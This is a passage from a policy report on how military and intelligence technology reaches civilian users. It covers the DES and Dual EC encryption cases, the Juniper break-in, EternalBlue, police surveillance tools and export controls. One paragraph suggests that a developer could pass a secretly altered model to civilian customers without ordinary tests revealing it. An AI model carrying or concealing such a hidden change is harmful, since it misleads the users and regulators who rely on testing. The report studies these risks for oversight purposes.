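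Senate investigators interviewed both the NSA and IBM. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that the NSA had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key and had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. The full study was classified, so the public could not check these conclusions.

Coppersmith, who had helped design the S-boxes at IBM, explained their design in 1994. By 1974 the team knew of an attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, that nobody had described publicly. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a known way and looks for patterns in the results. IBM chose the S-boxes to resist this attack. After talks with the NSA, it kept its reasons secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

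Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later developed the attack independently. They estimated that an attacker using it on DES would have to get the target to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing. Coppersmith considered that infeasible. He had a personal stake in the design, but other cryptographers could check its resistance to the attack because they had the complete cipher. Coppersmith credits IBM with strengthening DES and says only that the NSA provided "technical advice", although the NSA often gets the credit.

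The real weakness of DES was its key length, which had been public from the start. Most scientists the Senate committee consulted thought DES would be secure for at least five to ten years, but many organisations used it for longer. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

### Public-key cryptography

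With an older cipher such as DES, two people must share a secret key before they can exchange encrypted messages. In the 1960s the British armed forces struggled to distribute all the keys they needed. James Ellis, who worked on the problem at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had assumed that sharing a key in advance was unavoidable.

Ellis changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he describes the report's proposal, in which the person receiving a call adds noise to the line and then subtracts it, so an eavesdropper hears only the noise. The callers need no shared secret because the recipient takes part in the scrambling.

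In 1970 Ellis proved in a secret paper that written messages could work the same way. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The recipient multiplies two prime numbers and sends out the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the original primes, which are extremely hard to recover if they are large enough. Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, devised another method in 1974 and later a simple way for two strangers to agree on a key.

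American academics soon found the same ideas. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976, and three MIT researchers followed in 1977 with RSA, which Ellis considers only superficially different from Cocks's method. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* confirms that Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work, which GCHQ did not officially disclose until 1997. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery in parallel.

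Most everyday internet security now relies on public-key methods, but the commercial versions came from open research. If GCHQ had published promptly, civilians might have had the basic idea about six years earlier and a working method more than three years earlier. Ellis defends the secrecy, arguing that cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know least about it.

Schneier argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the intelligence agencies found the mathematics but "never understood its significance". If so, secrecy was especially harmful because it kept the idea from the people most likely to see its uses. Gross's study of wartime patents similarly found that secrecy mainly held back firms that were not military contractors.

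Some officials also wanted to control academic research. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned the IEEE, an engineers' association, that its members' work on codes might break export regulations. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that Meyer had acted alone and that the government had not harassed researchers. But it also found that vague rules had created uncertainty that did not help scholarship, and that the NSA had persuaded the National Science Foundation to give the agency a role in reviewing grant proposals.

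### Dual EC and the Juniper break-in

Encryption software uses random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In June 2006, NIST published a standard that included Dual EC, a random-number generator supplied by the NSA. Whoever chose the generator's two fixed constants could have kept a matching secret number and used it to predict future output from a small sample.

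*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs what NIST knew. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked where one of Dual EC's constants came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, replied that it was in effect the public half of a random private key. He added that the designers could have generated the constant another way, but that the NSA had blocked this and forbidden him to discuss it publicly. The paper points out that the alternative would have made a back door much harder to keep. The NSA said it had generated the constants in a "secure, classified way".

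NIST approved Dual EC despite several warnings. Kelsey later said that Niels Ferguson of Microsoft had reported the possible back door to an American standards committee in 2005. In spring 2006, researchers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that Dual EC's output was not random enough, and the Dutch team saw no reason to use it. The international standards body ISO had already included Dual EC in its standard in 2005, after the United States rejected ISO's draft and offered a 153-page replacement.

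Shumow and Ferguson made the problem public in August 2007 in a short conference talk, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual*. That November, Schneier's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* brought it to a wider audience. NIST answered that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number, and kept Dual EC in the standard.

The standard let users generate their own constants but advised against it. A product that used its own constants could not get federal certification, which many government customers required. Civilian certification therefore steered companies towards the NSA's constants.

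In September 2013 several newspapers, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that the agency had deliberately engineered the weakness. NIST then withdrew its recommendation. By then Dual EC was in dozens of commercial software libraries and was the default in one from RSA Security. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default. RSA denied that it had ever intended to weaken its products.

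Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said that the agency wanted Dual EC for its own use, that it expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and that others were free to use different constants. Bernstein and colleagues note that the NSA has not explained the certification rule or the payment to RSA.

Nobody has published the secret number, so there is no public proof that the NSA kept it. Bernstein and colleagues worked with other researchers to find out what someone who had it could do. They replaced the constants in commercial software with their own, then attacked the encrypted connections using a small computer cluster. They took from a few seconds to about an hour to break connections made with RSA's software, and up to three hours for Microsoft's, which did not use Dual EC by default.

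Juniper Networks, which makes network security equipment, added Dual EC to its ScreenOS software in 2008 with its own constant. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, examined dozens of versions of the software to reconstruct what happened next. In 2012 an intruder gained access to Juniper's source code and replaced the constant. If the intruder kept the matching secret, they could read customers' private traffic. Juniper did not disclose the problem until December 2015.

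In 2013 Juniper had wrongly told customers that ScreenOS was safe because it used Juniper's own constant and passed the output through a second generator. By then the software contained the intruder's constant, and a programming error in the 2008 version meant that the second generator never ran. An accredited laboratory had certified the software without noticing. Testing the output would not have revealed the changed constant, since the numbers looked equally random with either constant.

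Bloomberg Law's *Juniper Mystery Starts to Clear With Hackers, U.S. Role in View* (2021) begins a longer investigation into why Juniper chose Dual EC. In a copy on the BreachExchange mailing list, employees say the Pentagon made using Dual EC a condition of some future contracts. Some engineers were worried, but Juniper agreed in order to satisfy a large customer. The report also attributes the 2012 break-in to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing an internal document and two people involved in Juniper's investigation. The Pentagon declined to discuss its relationship with Juniper.

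If the employees are right, the Pentagon got a secretly designed component into a commercial product simply by being an important customer. It has similar influence over its AI suppliers. A developer that agreed to change its general model for the Pentagon could pass the change on to civilian customers, and ordinary tests might not reveal it.

### Encryption weakened for export

In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies needed a licence to export it, so many sold weaker versions abroad, typically with 40-bit secret keys and 512-bit public keys. The restrictions made foreign communications easier for American intelligence to read. In 1993 the NSA proposed the Clipper chip, which would have given users strong encryption while letting the government recover their keys. The government relaxed the export rules in stages and had lifted most of them by 2000.

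A public key needs to be much longer than a DES key because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every possible key. Researchers first publicly broke a 512-bit RSA key in 1999. By 2015 anyone could do it in three to four hours with $75 of rented computing, according to lecture slides from UC San Diego.

Web software had included the weak "export-grade" options so that it could communicate with exported products, and many servers still offered them in 2015. Modern browsers did not ask for these options, but that year researchers discovered two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that let someone controlling the connection trick a browser into using weak encryption.

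According to the UC San Diego slides, 10 to 25 percent of popular websites were vulnerable to FREAK, which targets RSA keys. Logjam targets the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman published. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) found that 8.4 percent of the 539,000 encrypted sites among the world's million most popular, or about 45,000, were vulnerable to Logjam in March 2015. The study also scanned the internet as a whole and found that, among servers with certificates that browsers trust, 3.4 percent were vulnerable to Logjam and 4.9 percent supported the weak option.

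Shared settings made the problem worse. About 82 percent of the vulnerable sites used the same 512-bit number, which came with popular web server software. After a week of preparatory calculations for that number, Adrian and colleagues could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. They measured how many sites were exposed but did not count criminal attackers. The major browsers soon began to reject such short keys.

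Export limits may also have weakened mobile phone encryption. Designers in France produced the GEA-1 cipher in 1998 for second-generation phone networks. Under its written requirements, it had to be "generally exportable" under the restrictions of the time. In 2021 researchers found that they could break it in about 2⁴⁰ steps, or roughly a trillion, so it gave only as much protection as a 40-bit key. They suspect the designers weakened it deliberately to meet European export rules.

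### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was a tool for breaking into computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years, though the agency has never publicly confirmed that the tool was its own. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft after learning that the tool had been stolen, and Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. How the group obtained it remains unclear.

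Many organisations had not installed the fix. On 12 May the WannaCry attack, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The attackers locked users' files and demanded payment. In England the attack disrupted at least 81 of the 236 health service trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The British government later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates made at the time put the worldwide damage at anywhere from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion.

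NotPetya followed on 27 June. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for the attack, which was aimed at Ukraine but spread to companies around the world. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and the drug maker Merck lost $870 million. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion. EternalBlue caused only part of that damage, because NotPetya also spread using stolen passwords.

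No civilian regulator could have checked EternalBlue before it left the NSA, because it was stolen. Only better security inside the agency, or an earlier decision to tell Microsoft about the flaw, could have prevented the leak. The same would be true of a military AI model if someone stole its weights.

### What did the exemptions cause?

No general civilian law governed the quality of encryption, so none of the five cases involved an exemption like the one in the EU's AI Act. But the security agencies had a comparable freedom to work in secret and withhold their reasons from civilian bodies. The table sorts the outcomes and gives a judgement on whether each would have happened without that freedom.

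| Case | Outcome | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| DES | Benefit, with a short key | Probably the strong S-boxes, but perhaps not the short key |
| Public-key cryptography | No flow | Yes; academics found it independently |
| Dual EC | Hidden flaw | Probably not |
| Export-grade encryption | Side effect of regulation | Yes; the government openly restricted civilian products |
| EternalBlue | Theft | Perhaps; criminals also find and keep software flaws |

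Dual EC is the strongest evidence that security exemptions can harm civilian users. If a standards body had required every designer to show how they generated their constants, it would have exposed or prevented the back door. Yet the case does not fully meet the fifth condition, that nothing checks the technology as it leaves. NIST reviewed Dual EC, outside experts criticised it in time, and laboratories certified the products that used it. These checks failed because NIST relied on the NSA's judgement.

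NIST may have felt it had little choice. In a draft of the standard, Kelsey wrote "here's the limit of my competence" beside a passage on the mathematics and asked for help from "one of the NSA guys". Civilian AI regulators depend less on the security agencies, because universities and companies employ many people who understand AI models. But outside experts could criticise Dual EC only because NIST had published it in full. They could not examine a company's AI model in the same way unless the company released the weights, and even then they might not know what to look for.

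These cases are also the ones that became public. The historical record would not include a back door that an agency planted and nobody leaked or discovered.

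## How did surveillance tools move from war and intelligence to police and private buyers?

Some surveillance tools came to the police from war or espionage, but others have weaker military origins than critics suggest. Veterans of the US Air Force and of Israeli intelligence used skills they had learned in service to build products for police. The Pentagon also paid for early research on face recognition and crime prediction, but police wanted both and helped to shape them. Police usually used a tool for years before a court or outside watchdog examined it.

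| Tool | Early backers | Buyers | First outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live face recognition | Pentagon counterdrug office, from 1993 | Police, border agencies, shops | British court, 2019 |
| Crime prediction (PredPol) | National Science Foundation and US Army | Police, from 2011 | Los Angeles police inspector general, 2019 |
| Cell-site simulators | A defence contractor with military and intelligence customers | FBI, then local police | US magistrate judge, 1995; first appeals ruling to require a warrant, 2016 |
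| City-wide aerial cameras | US Air Force, then private donors | Baltimore police, 2016 and 2020 | US district court, 2020 |
| Pegasus spyware | Private investors | Governments, from about 2011 | US district court, in a case filed in 2019 |

### Face recognition: from FERET to Clearview and Corsight

In 1993 the Pentagon's counterdrug technology office started the Face Recognition Technology programme, FERET. It ran until 1998 and cost more than $6.5 million, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)*. Defence and police officials jointly judged 24 proposals and awarded contracts to five teams, including groups at MIT and the University of Southern California.

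FERET's most lasting contribution was a fair test of face recognition. Researchers had often reported accuracy above 95 percent, but usually on photographs they had taken of fewer than 50 people. FERET collected 14,126 images of 1,199 people and withheld some for testing. Rockefeller University and several other institutions took the tests without FERET funding. NIST says many of the algorithms in the programme became the foundation of commercial systems.

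Police use was part of the plan for FERET from the start. Phillips, Rauss and Der (1996), in *FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results*, describe two main uses. One is searching a police mug book for, say, the 20 people who most resemble a suspect, with a trained officer making the final decision. The other is monitoring a doorway or an airport for a few wanted people. They also foresaw uses at cash machines and in issuing driving licences. *Mr Interdiction, the 1980s War on Drugs, and Building Future Infrastructure* ties FERET to the war on drugs, which it argues had replaced the Cold War as the main justification for such research.

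By 2000 companies were selling finished face recognition products, and the DoD Counterdrug Technology Development Program Office joined the National Institute of Justice, a civilian research agency, in sponsoring a test of them. The first court ruling on live face recognition by police came in Britain in 2019, when the High Court rejected a challenge to South Wales Police, which had begun scanning crowds in 2017. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled the practice unlawful, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The force had also not properly checked the software for racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had made such a check harder by refusing to reveal its training data, citing commercial confidentiality rather than military secrecy.

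Clearview AI, an American company founded in 2017, took a different route. It copied photographs from websites and social media into a searchable database and sold access mainly to police. Clearview's attitude to consent did not come from the Pentagon, whose FERET program managers had been more cautious. Phillips and colleagues write that they initially shared the FERET database only within the United States because of legal concerns about people's rights to their own images.

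Private companies also tried Clearview's software. Clearview agreed in May 2022 not to give most private businesses in the United States access to its face database, as part of a settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, which had sued it. Shops could still buy other face recognition products. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using the technology for five years, after its system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

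Britain's data protection regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022, and the appeal tested whether a supplier shares its customers' exemption. A tribunal cancelled the fine in October 2023 because Clearview sold only to police, national security agencies and their contractors outside Britain and the EU (DLA Piper, 2025). The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025 (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). It held that the exemption did not cover a private company processing personal data, even for foreign states (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The EU AI Act, by contrast, expressly exempts private suppliers of exclusively military or security systems.

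Clearview has permission to appeal. The company denies monitoring anyone's behaviour and argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). In the United States, the Seventh Circuit threw out a settlement of privacy claims against Clearview, partly because the settlement's benefits were "meager" (Law360, *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*).

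Public purchasing rules have not always exposed new uses of surveillance tools before they began. Kimery (2026) found in agency records that the Bureau of Indian Affairs had Clearview AI's facial recognition running months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person cases (*Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*).

Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, used Corsight AI's facial recognition software in Gaza before British police put it in their vans. According to DIMSE, a database on Israeli security exports, Corsight started in Tel Aviv in 2019 as a commercial joint venture, and several of its researchers had served in Unit 8200. Al Jazeera's *UK police to use AI facial recognition tech linked to Israel’s war* reports that Israeli officials doubted the software's accuracy after wrongful arrests.

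Byline Times' *Police Force Faces Backlash Over Facial Recognition Technology Linked to Surveillance* (2025) identified Corsight as the developer of the system Essex Police used. That April, after a six-month trial in Essex, Corsight and its British partner Digital Barriers became one of three suppliers for a rollout worth about £20 million. The government plans to expand the national fleet from 10 vans to more than 50. Al Jazeera asked the home secretary what checks officials had made on the suppliers and received no response.

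Essex Police commissioned its own check, in which University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past the cameras. The system recognised about half of those on the watchlist. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that it was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others. It misidentified only six people, but four of them were Black, compared with a quarter of the sample. If errors fell on participants at random, four or more of the six would be Black only about 4 percent of the time.

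The force paused its scanning, worked with the supplier and later said it was ready to resume. The results do not link the bias to Gaza. The bias may have arisen because developers trained the algorithm too heavily on Black faces, and experts think changes to the settings could correct it. Britain has no statute written for police use of this technology, though Statewatch reported in June 2026 that one was coming.

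### PredPol and the war in Iraq

PredPol, a program that told police where to expect crime, had a looser connection to war. Its mathematics came from earthquake research. An earthquake makes aftershocks nearby more likely, and a burglary similarly makes another burglary on the same street more likely for a while. George Mohler, Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues applied this idea to burglaries in Los Angeles in a 2011 paper. In simplified form, the expected rate of crime at place *x* and time *t* is:

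λ(x, t) = μ(x) + Σ g(x − xᵢ, t − tᵢ)

The first term, μ, is the usual crime rate at that place. Each earlier crime *i* adds a boost, g, which shrinks with distance and time. If a block usually has 0.10 burglaries a week and each burglary adds 0.04 to the following week's rate, two burglaries in one week raise the predicted rate for the next week to 0.18.

The Army Research Office helped fund the group, and some of its members used the same kind of model to study civilian deaths in Iraq. SF Weekly reported in 2013 that PredPol grew out of Pentagon-funded work on tracking insurgents. The published papers suggest a less direct link. The Iraq study was published in 2012, after the burglary paper, and the civilian National Science Foundation had also funded the group's research on crime. The Army funded general mathematics that suited both problems.

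Police in Santa Cruz and Los Angeles began trials of PredPol in 2011. The best evidence for it is a randomised trial that Mohler and colleagues published in 2015. The algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did, and patrols that followed its forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4 percent. Several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol.

Later evaluations were less favourable. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug crime records and found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, because the records reflected where police had already looked. PredPol replied that it did not forecast drug crime. Brantingham and colleagues found no significant racial difference in arrests during the Los Angeles trial, but their study compared PredPol's patrols with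 existing police practice, which could itself have been biased.

The inspector general who oversees the Los Angeles police reviewed the program in 2019 and could not tell from the department's data whether it worked. The department dropped it in 2020, citing costs. In 2023 The Markup checked 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. A low match rate is unsurprising for forecasts about one small area during one shift, so a fair test would also compare them with forecasts from another method. But it is a poor sign that Plainfield's police said they had hardly used the forecasts they paid for.

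The EU AI Act's ban on predicting crime solely by profiling a person would not have applied to PredPol, because PredPol made predictions about places.

### Phone trackers and aerial cameras in Baltimore

A cell-site simulator imitates a mobile phone mast. Nearby phones connect to it and send it their identifying numbers, and officers can follow one phone's signal to a building. Harris Corporation, an American defence contractor, made the best-known model, the StingRay. The company served military and intelligence customers before local police. Federal counterterrorism grants paid for many of the later police purchases.

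A federal magistrate judge in California ruled in 1995 that investigators did not need a court order to use such a device. For years, few other judges had the chance to rule on the question, because the FBI required local forces to sign non-disclosure agreements before they could acquire the equipment. Baltimore's 2011 agreement barred police and prosecutors from revealing the device in court without the FBI's permission, and required them to seek dismissal of a case if the FBI asked. The FBI argued that publicity would help criminals and terrorists evade the technique.

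In 2015 a Baltimore detective testified that the department had used cell-site simulators about 4,300 times since 2007. Officers commonly got court orders to record call data without explaining that they would use a simulator. In March 2016 a Maryland appeals court ruled in *State v. Andrews* that police needed a warrant, and criticised the department's nondisclosure agreement for keeping judges from learning facts they needed to protect constitutional rights. The Justice Department had told its own agents six months earlier to get warrants in most cases.

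Baltimore also tried a camera system based on military technology. Ross McNutt, a retired Air Force officer, had helped develop Angel Fire, which American forces flew over Iraq from 2007. It photographed a whole town about once a second, so after a bombing, analysts could trace the bomber's car back through the images to where it had come from. McNutt then started a company, Persistent Surveillance Systems, to offer the same service to police.

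Baltimore police tested an aerial surveillance system in 2016 without telling the public. The philanthropists Laura and John Arnold paid for the trial, so it did not need a public vote on funding. Bloomberg Businessweek revealed the trial that August. The city ran a second, openly announced trial from May to October 2020, again with the Arnolds' money. The aircraft could photograph about 90 percent of the city in daylight, and each person appeared as little more than a dot.

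Local activists sued, but a district judge declined to stop the flights in April 2020, and a panel of the federal appeals court agreed. In June 2021 the full court reversed that decision by eight votes to seven in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*. The majority held that police needed a warrant because the stored images let them reconstruct people's movements over many days. The programme had already ended by then, although the court often gets the credit. The last flight was in October 2020, and the city cancelled the contract in February 2021. The ruling still mattered for the images police had kept and for any other city considering the service.

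### Pegasus and WhatsApp's lawsuit

NSO Group, an Israeli company founded in 2010, sells the phone spyware Pegasus to governments. The New York Times Magazine reported in 2022 that almost all of NSO's researchers were veterans of Israeli intelligence, many of them from Unit 8200. That background is common among Israeli engineers because the country conscripts most of its young people, and it does not prove that the researchers took secret tools with them. But finding flaws in phones is a rare skill, the state had trained many of NSO's staff, and no regulator checks the transfer of such skills to private companies.

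NSO needs an export licence from Israel's defence ministry for each sale. The ministry considers Israel's security and foreign policy. A licence does not protect the people whose phones a customer attacks, who have included journalists and human rights campaigners.

Meta, then called Facebook, sued NSO in October 2019 for using WhatsApp's servers to attack users' phones. Like Clearview in Britain, NSO tried to share its customers' legal protection, claiming immunity as an agent of foreign governments. The trial judge rejected that claim in July 2020, and an appeals judge called it an "easy case" in 2021, according to Insurance Journal's *US Court Rejects Israeli Firm’s Immunity From Facebook Suit Over Malware* (2021).

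WhatsApp won its case against NSO Group on liability in late 2024, and a jury awarded it damages in 2025, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). In October 2025 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp but cut the punitive damages from $167.3 million to $4 million, CyberScoop reported in *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. The final judgment was $4,447,190. NSO had warned that the order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and it appealed the whole outcome. Hamilton refused to suspend the order during the appeal.

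The order has proved hard to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, and a Meta investigator described 23 new accounts with technical signs of NSO testing. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* that Hamilton refused on 16 October because WhatsApp had not provided enough detail. WhatsApp had withheld its detection methods for fear of teaching spyware companies to avoid them. Apple dropped its lawsuit against NSO in 2024 over a similar fear.

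### What governments buy from the market

Surveillance capability also moves from companies to the state. *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, by Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center (Just Security, July 2026), describes how American agencies buy data that they might otherwise need a warrant to obtain. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of location records, and in June 2026 it extended that reasoning to much shorter periods. Agencies argue that these rulings cover only data they demand, and that they may buy similar records from data brokers.

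The purchases appear to be large. According to press reports that Patel cites, US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from consumer apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several military branches reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grew by over 100 billion records a day. *ICE's $125M Thomson Reuters deal adds data layer to identity targeting systems* (Kimery, 2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $125 million data and analytics deal with Thomson Reuters in 2026. *Clearview stories* (Cushing and Masnick) discusses a leaked ICE document that lists phone location data and face recognition apps among the tools available to ICE officials.

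Commercial language models make such data more useful. Older software such as Palantir's mostly linked records that shared a name, phone number or other identifier. Language models can read unsorted posts and transcripts, and researchers have used them to match anonymous accounts to real people and to infer political views. Patel worries that an analyst could ask a model who in a dataset is likely to join a protest. The answers could be wrong, and one study of five models found that they overestimated the chance that their answers were right by 20 to 60 percent.

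These studies show what the models can do but are not evidence that the Pentagon does it. The Pentagon says law and policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University, quoted in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), thought it "seems unlikely" the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model for that purpose. A former Pentagon official told Axios (*AI's mass surveillance problem*, 2026) that existing policy was sufficient and that the dispute with Anthropic was mostly about personalities and politics.

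The Pentagon reportedly wanted Anthropic to allow analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing, according to EPIC, which cites the New York Times. The Spokesman-Review reports that Anthropic refused this request, though it had accepted the National Security Agency's use of its model on material collected under the foreign surveillance statute. Whether the request amounts to mass surveillance depends on whether that term covers purchased data, and the Pentagon holds that it does not.

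The rules give agencies much discretion over buying commercial data. A 2024 framework lets each agency decide which datasets are sensitive. The House passed a bill to restrict purchases that year, but the Senate did not take it up. Data brokers were already collecting these records for advertisers, so the records did not originate in secret government work, but government purchases give brokers another reason to keep collecting them.

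### Do tools keep the assumptions of their first use?

Ajanovic of EDRi told Besliu about military systems that still treat people as potential threats when used in civilian life. Baltimore's aircraft are the best example. An army hunting bombers in Iraq could record a whole town without a warrant, and the company sold Baltimore the same method. The appeals court objected to the ability to trace anyone's past movements, which had made the method useful in Iraq.

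Cell-site simulators support a different version of the claim. Police could use the devices under ordinary warrants, as they later did. But the habit of secrecy persisted, and the FBI wrote it into contracts and applied it to routine local crime. A technical inspection of the devices would not have revealed that problem.

Ajanovic's claim fits the other cases less well. The bias that Lum and Isaac found came from police records, not from data on Iraq. Corsight claims its system can recognise people from poor images with less than half the face visible. This worries Frank Slijper of PAX, because errors could have serious consequences when such a system spreads beyond military use. His concern is a reasonable basis for testing the system, but the Essex trial produced very few false matches, and a police force can choose its own watchlist and settings.

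Military origin probably mattered most for the aerial cameras. Police had no comparable system, and even after McNutt offered them one, private donors had to pay for it in Baltimore. Police would have wanted a way to find phones anyway, but they got a finished device from defence work, and the FBI's agreements delayed judicial review.

Police demand would probably have produced the other three tools anyway. Officers searched mug books and mapped crime long before FERET or PredPol. The Pentagon's database and tests did likely make face recognition usable some years sooner. The Italian company Hacking Team was selling spyware to police before NSO existed, so NSO's intelligence veterans did not create that market, though they may have made a better product.

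## Do export controls close the channel?

Export controls make it hard to send military technology abroad, but they do little to check what reaches civilian users at home. An American company needs no export licence to sell software to an American hospital. When a foreign sale needs one, officials ask who the buyer is and what it might do with the product, but do not test whether the product treats patients fairly. In June 2026, however, the US government used export law to force two commercial AI models off the market worldwide. Critics say the government now licenses the most advanced models in secret, while the government says its programme is voluntary.

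### Arms rules and dual-use rules

The United States has two main sets of export rules. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other items on the US Munitions List, along with related software and technical data. They also cover services, such as teaching a foreign army to use a listed weapon. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items and most other goods, software and technology.

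An exporter works out which rules apply in this order:

1. **Check the Munitions List.** If the list describes the item, the arms rules apply, even if the customer is a civilian.
2. **Test parts and software.** Many entries also cover parts and software "specially designed" for a listed item. A part can escape if it is equivalent to one already used in a civilian product, or if records from the time show that the developer meant it for both military and civilian products.
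3. **Check Commerce's list.** Each entry gives a technical description and the reasons for control, which determine the destinations that need a licence.
4. **Treat anything else as unlisted.** The exporter then needs a licence only in special cases, such as an embargoed country, a blacklisted buyer or work on nuclear weapons.

If the answer is unclear, the exporter can ask the State Department for a ruling.

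Under the second step, a company benefits from planning civilian sales from the start, because early records of that plan can keep a part out of the arms rules. The EU AI Act has the opposite effect, because a supplier that plans civilian sales loses the defence exemption.

A part on the Munitions List stays under the arms rules after a manufacturer builds it into something else, so one component can bring a whole product under them. Exporters call this the "see-through rule". In 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $15 million to settle charges that it had exported airliners containing a small gyroscopic sensor also used in a missile. The arms rules have no minimum threshold for such parts, but the dual-use rules usually don't cover a foreign product with American parts if the controlled parts make up no more than 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for a few destinations.

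The see-through rule works best for parts that an inspector can find. If a company trains a model on controlled technical data, nobody can inspect the weights and identify the controlled component.

Both sets of rules exclude published information and the results of basic research that scientists are free to publish. Licensing has little purpose once anyone can read the material, and requiring a licence to publish raises free speech problems, as opponents of the 1990s encryption controls argued in court. Since 1985, US policy has been to classify federally funded basic research that needs protection and leave the rest as open as possible. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that governments may come to restrict publication and researchers' travel to keep a military advantage,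 because civilian and military AI are so similar.

### How tightly the rules hold military technology

On paper, export controls are tighter for technology from defence work than for civilian technology. A model tuned on classified reports could fall under the arms rules solely because it is classified, since the Munitions List has a category for classified items not listed elsewhere in it. The commercial model it was built from might need no licence for export to most countries.

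The limits also apply inside the United States. If a company shows controlled technical data to a foreign engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's country (a "deemed export"). Permanent residents are exempt, but AI companies employ many people on temporary visas. A company with an arms-controlled project must obtain licences for those people or keep them off it. The company therefore has a reason to separate military from commercial staff, which should slow the spread of know-how.

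Some companies avoid controlled technology. After Congress moved commercial satellites onto the Munitions List in 1999, a European manufacturer advertised satellites that contained no American arms-controlled parts.

If the company in the opening example is American, export controls would in practice stop it from basing its public chatbot on the arms-controlled version, because foreigners use the chatbot. But the company could sell that version to an American bank without an export licence, if its contract and the secrecy rules allowed the sale and the bank kept the model away from foreign staff and branches.

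The engineers' fix for long reports would be even easier to reuse. If the method works on any language model and is not itself classified, it probably falls outside both control lists. The company could then use it for all its customers, including those abroad.

Applying for an export licence would not lead to the tests that civilian AI law requires. Reviewers may consider human rights abroad, and in 2021 the US Commerce Department blacklisted NSO Group over abuses of its spyware. But when an American police force buys from an American supplier, the purchase does not go through export review.

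Many other security laws have the same foreign focus. The law firm Steptoe's guide, *Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law* (2024), covers several, including rules on foreign investment, sanctions and data transfers. It notes that such laws can reach AI "with no clear, direct connection to national security". Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argued in Lawfare in July 2026 that export controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading, and that the United States would do better to regulate it at home.

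### Attempts to control surveillance tools

Export controls on surveillance tools have come closest to protecting civilians. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods to control and apply them through their own laws. In December 2013 its members added to the lists systems for large-scale monitoring of internet traffic and products connected with "intrusion software", such as the spyware that Hacking Team sold.

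The definition covered software that evades a device's monitoring or defeats its protections, and then extracts data or makes the device follow outside instructions. The members controlled the products that create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

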